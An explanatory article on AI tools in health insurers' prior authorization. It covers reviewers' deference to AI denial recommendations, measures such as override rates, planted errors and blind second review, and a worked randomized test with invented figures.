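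The brief describes one problem as a "toothless human-in-the-loop." An AI summary may give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer, and managers may press them to follow the software. Reviewers may also lack the time, expertise and incentives to correct the software, according to Stanford Health Policy's account of the *Health Affairs* article. The brief also warns about models trained on an insurer's past denials.

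Like MACPAC, the researchers found no study that compared denials with and without AI. They also explained that insurers' figures on speed don't help much, because a short average could come from automatic approvals or from hasty denials. How long people spend on the files they deny is more relevant. Becker's *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say* reports that insurers have not shared that number.

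The brief proposes that insurers:

- vet each tool before using it and monitor it afterward, with the closest scrutiny for tools that could wrongly signal that a request is not approvable;
- check for bias and update models when coverage policies change, instead of watching only speed and denial rates;
- train reviewers to recognize the tools' common errors;
- disclose which tools they use, how they use them and with what results.

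Its strictest proposal would require insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses the rest without seeing an AI-written summary or recommendation to deny. Texas legislators dropped a similar ban on AI recommendations from their bill.

The experiments support keeping denial recommendations off the screen, because people follow wrong ones. The case against summaries is less clear. A good summary might include the one note in a 400-page record that justifies the care, which a tired reviewer might miss. The researchers accept that reviews would save less time under their proposal. An attestation would also be hard to verify without logs of what each reviewer saw.

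### What insurers and regulators can measure

Several measures could show whether reviewers do more than sign. Each can mislead.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per file | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the record | A file can stay open while the reviewer does something else |
| Files opened | Denials issued without opening the medical record | Reviewers can open a document without reading it, or open only the page the software cites |
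| Override rate in each direction | How often reviewers reject proposed denials, and how often they reject proposed approvals | A low rate can mean good advice or inattentive reviewers |
| Planted errors | The share of known mistakes that reviewers catch | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Blind second review | Whether another clinician would decide the same way | Both clinicians may apply the same faulty criteria |
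| Denial rates by route | Whether reviewers deny more of the requests that software refers to them | Referred requests are harder to begin with |

Time per file can reveal reviews done impossibly fast, but it is a poor test of whether reviewers defer to the machine. The caseworkers in Gosciak's study took a median of about 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it, even though its wrong suggestions made their answers much less accurate. Checking which files a reviewer opened has a similar limit, since the physicians in Chanda's study were misled by sources they had looked at and rated.

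The override rate is easy to misread because it doesn't show whether reviewers reversed the right decisions. Suppose software recommends 1,000 denials, of which 50 are wrong. One team of reviewers studies the files and reverses exactly those 50. Another team barely reads the files and reverses 50 at random, which would correct only two or three of the wrong denials. Both teams have an override rate of 5%. A rate that combines reversed denials with reversed approvals is even less informative, because reviewers could reach a respectable total by turning many proposed approvals into denials without ever reversing a proposed denial.

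Planted errors avoid this ambiguity because the insurer knows the right answer. It could take closed files on which several clinicians agreed, attach a wrong recommendation to each, put them in the normal queue and stop the resulting letters from going out. If reviewers caught 30 of 40 errors, the catch rate would be 75%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. The errors should resemble real ones, such as a summary that leaves out the hip patient's recent fall. Some of the files should deserve denial, or reviewers will learn that they can safely approve anything odd.

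In a blind second review, another clinician reads the patient's record without knowing the first decision or the software's advice. Careful clinicians disagree on some cases even without AI advice, so a 15% disagreement rate, for example, means little until the insurer knows how often two reviewers disagree when neither has seen that advice. Reviews by clinicians from outside the company would be more convincing, since colleagues share the company's training and its reading of the criteria.

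Medicare's WISeR pilot tracks speed, the burden on physicians and the share of denials overturned, the last as a proxy for the AI's accuracy, according to HFMA, an association of health care finance managers. Planted errors or a blind second review would also reveal mistakes that nobody challenges.

### A randomized test with 800 files

These measures describe how reviewers behave with the software. To find out whether it changes their decisions, an insurer has to compare what the same reviewers decide with and without it. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a precedent in child protection, a field experiment in which researchers randomly chose the households for which social workers would see an algorithm's risk score.

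In an invented example, an insurer's software refers 800 requests for nursing care to the insurer's reviewers. The software produces a recommendation for every request, but a random draw determines whether the reviewer sees it. Reviewers deny 120 of the 400 requests (30%) where they see the recommendation and 88 of the 400 (22%) where they don't.

The difference is 8 percentage points, but it needs a margin of error because chance could have put slightly more hard cases in one group. The standard error is the square root of (0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400) + (0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 400), or about 3.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 6 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 2 to 14 points. The interval excludes zero, so the recommendations probably did raise denials, but the effect could be small or very large. If the insurer refers 10,000 such requests a year, showing the recommendation would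 lead to about 800 extra denials (plausibly 200 to 1,400), all signed by a clinician.

Because the software also saved the recommendations it did not show, the insurer can see where the extra denials came from.

| Software's recommendation | Denied when reviewers saw it | Denied when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Deny (160 files in each group) | 104 (65%) | 64 (40%) |
| Approve (240 files in each group) | 16 (7%) | 24 (10%) |
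| All 400 files | 120 (30%) | 88 (22%) |

This breakdown shows how the override rate alone can overstate reviewers' independence. Reviewers who saw a proposed denial approved the claim anyway 35% of the time, while reviewers who couldn't see the advice approved 60% of the same kind of file. The recommendation apparently changed about a quarter of those decisions. It may also have prevented a few denials where the software favored approval, although that difference is small enough to be chance. Even if both groups denied the same share of claims overall, the advice could still have had an effect, because extra denials in some files could cancel extra approvals in others.

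#### Checking which decisions were right

A higher denial rate doesn't show that the extra denials were wrong. Reviewers using the software may have found evidence that unaided reviewers missed, which is how UnitedHealthcare explained the rise in denials when it tested its automated approval model. Checking this would require outside clinicians to reread the files without knowing the decision, the recommendation or the file's group. The table gives two possible results, both consistent with denial rates of 30% and 22%.

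| Result of the blind check | Advice shown | Advice hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **If the advice misled reviewers** | | |
| Wrong denials | 48 | 20 |
| Wrong approvals | 8 | 12 |
| **If the advice helped reviewers** | | |
| Wrong denials | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong approvals | 8 | 40 |

If the advice misled reviewers, it caused 28 more wrong denials and prevented only four wrong approvals, so the insurer should hide it from them or show it only when it favors approval. If the advice helped, it prevented 32 wrong approvals and harmed no additional patients, and the higher denial rate would be an improvement under the insurer's own coverage rules.

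The clinicians have to reread approvals as well as denials. If they checked only the denials, they would find 12 mistakes in each group in the second case and conclude that the advice made no difference. They could save time by rereading random samples of approvals and denials, as long as the samples were large enough. They should also record cases in which a coverage rule seems unreasonable, since a reviewer can apply a bad rule correctly.

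#### Details that could spoil the test

Each reviewer should handle files of both kinds. If the insurer assigned half of its reviewers to each group, two or three unusually strict reviewers could produce much of an 8-point gap. A patient with several requests should stay in one group, as the households did in the child protection experiment. Reviewers should work under their normal quotas, because a test with extra time would measure a kind of review that most patients never get.

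The insurer has to decide what to hide. Removing the recommendation but leaving an AI-written summary would test only the recommendation's effect, and the summary could still steer the reviewer. Reviewers in both groups would also know that the software had not approved the file, so this test can't settle the routing objection. To test that objection, the insurer could add some requests that the software would have approved to the queue without telling reviewers which they were. If reviewers then denied fewer of the difficult requests, knowing that the software had held a file back was probably making them stricter.

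The insurer would need more files to detect a smaller effect. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 22% to 26% would take about 1,800 files in each group. The insurer should publish the plan before starting, so that it can't stop early when the results look good or report only the types of care in which the software did well.

The same method could test the industry's more optimistic claims. Brian Covino, the chief medical officer of Cohere Health, told Medical Economics that AI should lower denial rates if insurers use it correctly. Cohere, which screens WISeR requests in Texas, could hide its software's advice on a random half of the files that go to clinicians. Testing Covino's whole claim would also require a group of requests that go straight to a clinician without software screening, because automatic approvals could reduce denials before a reviewer sees a file.
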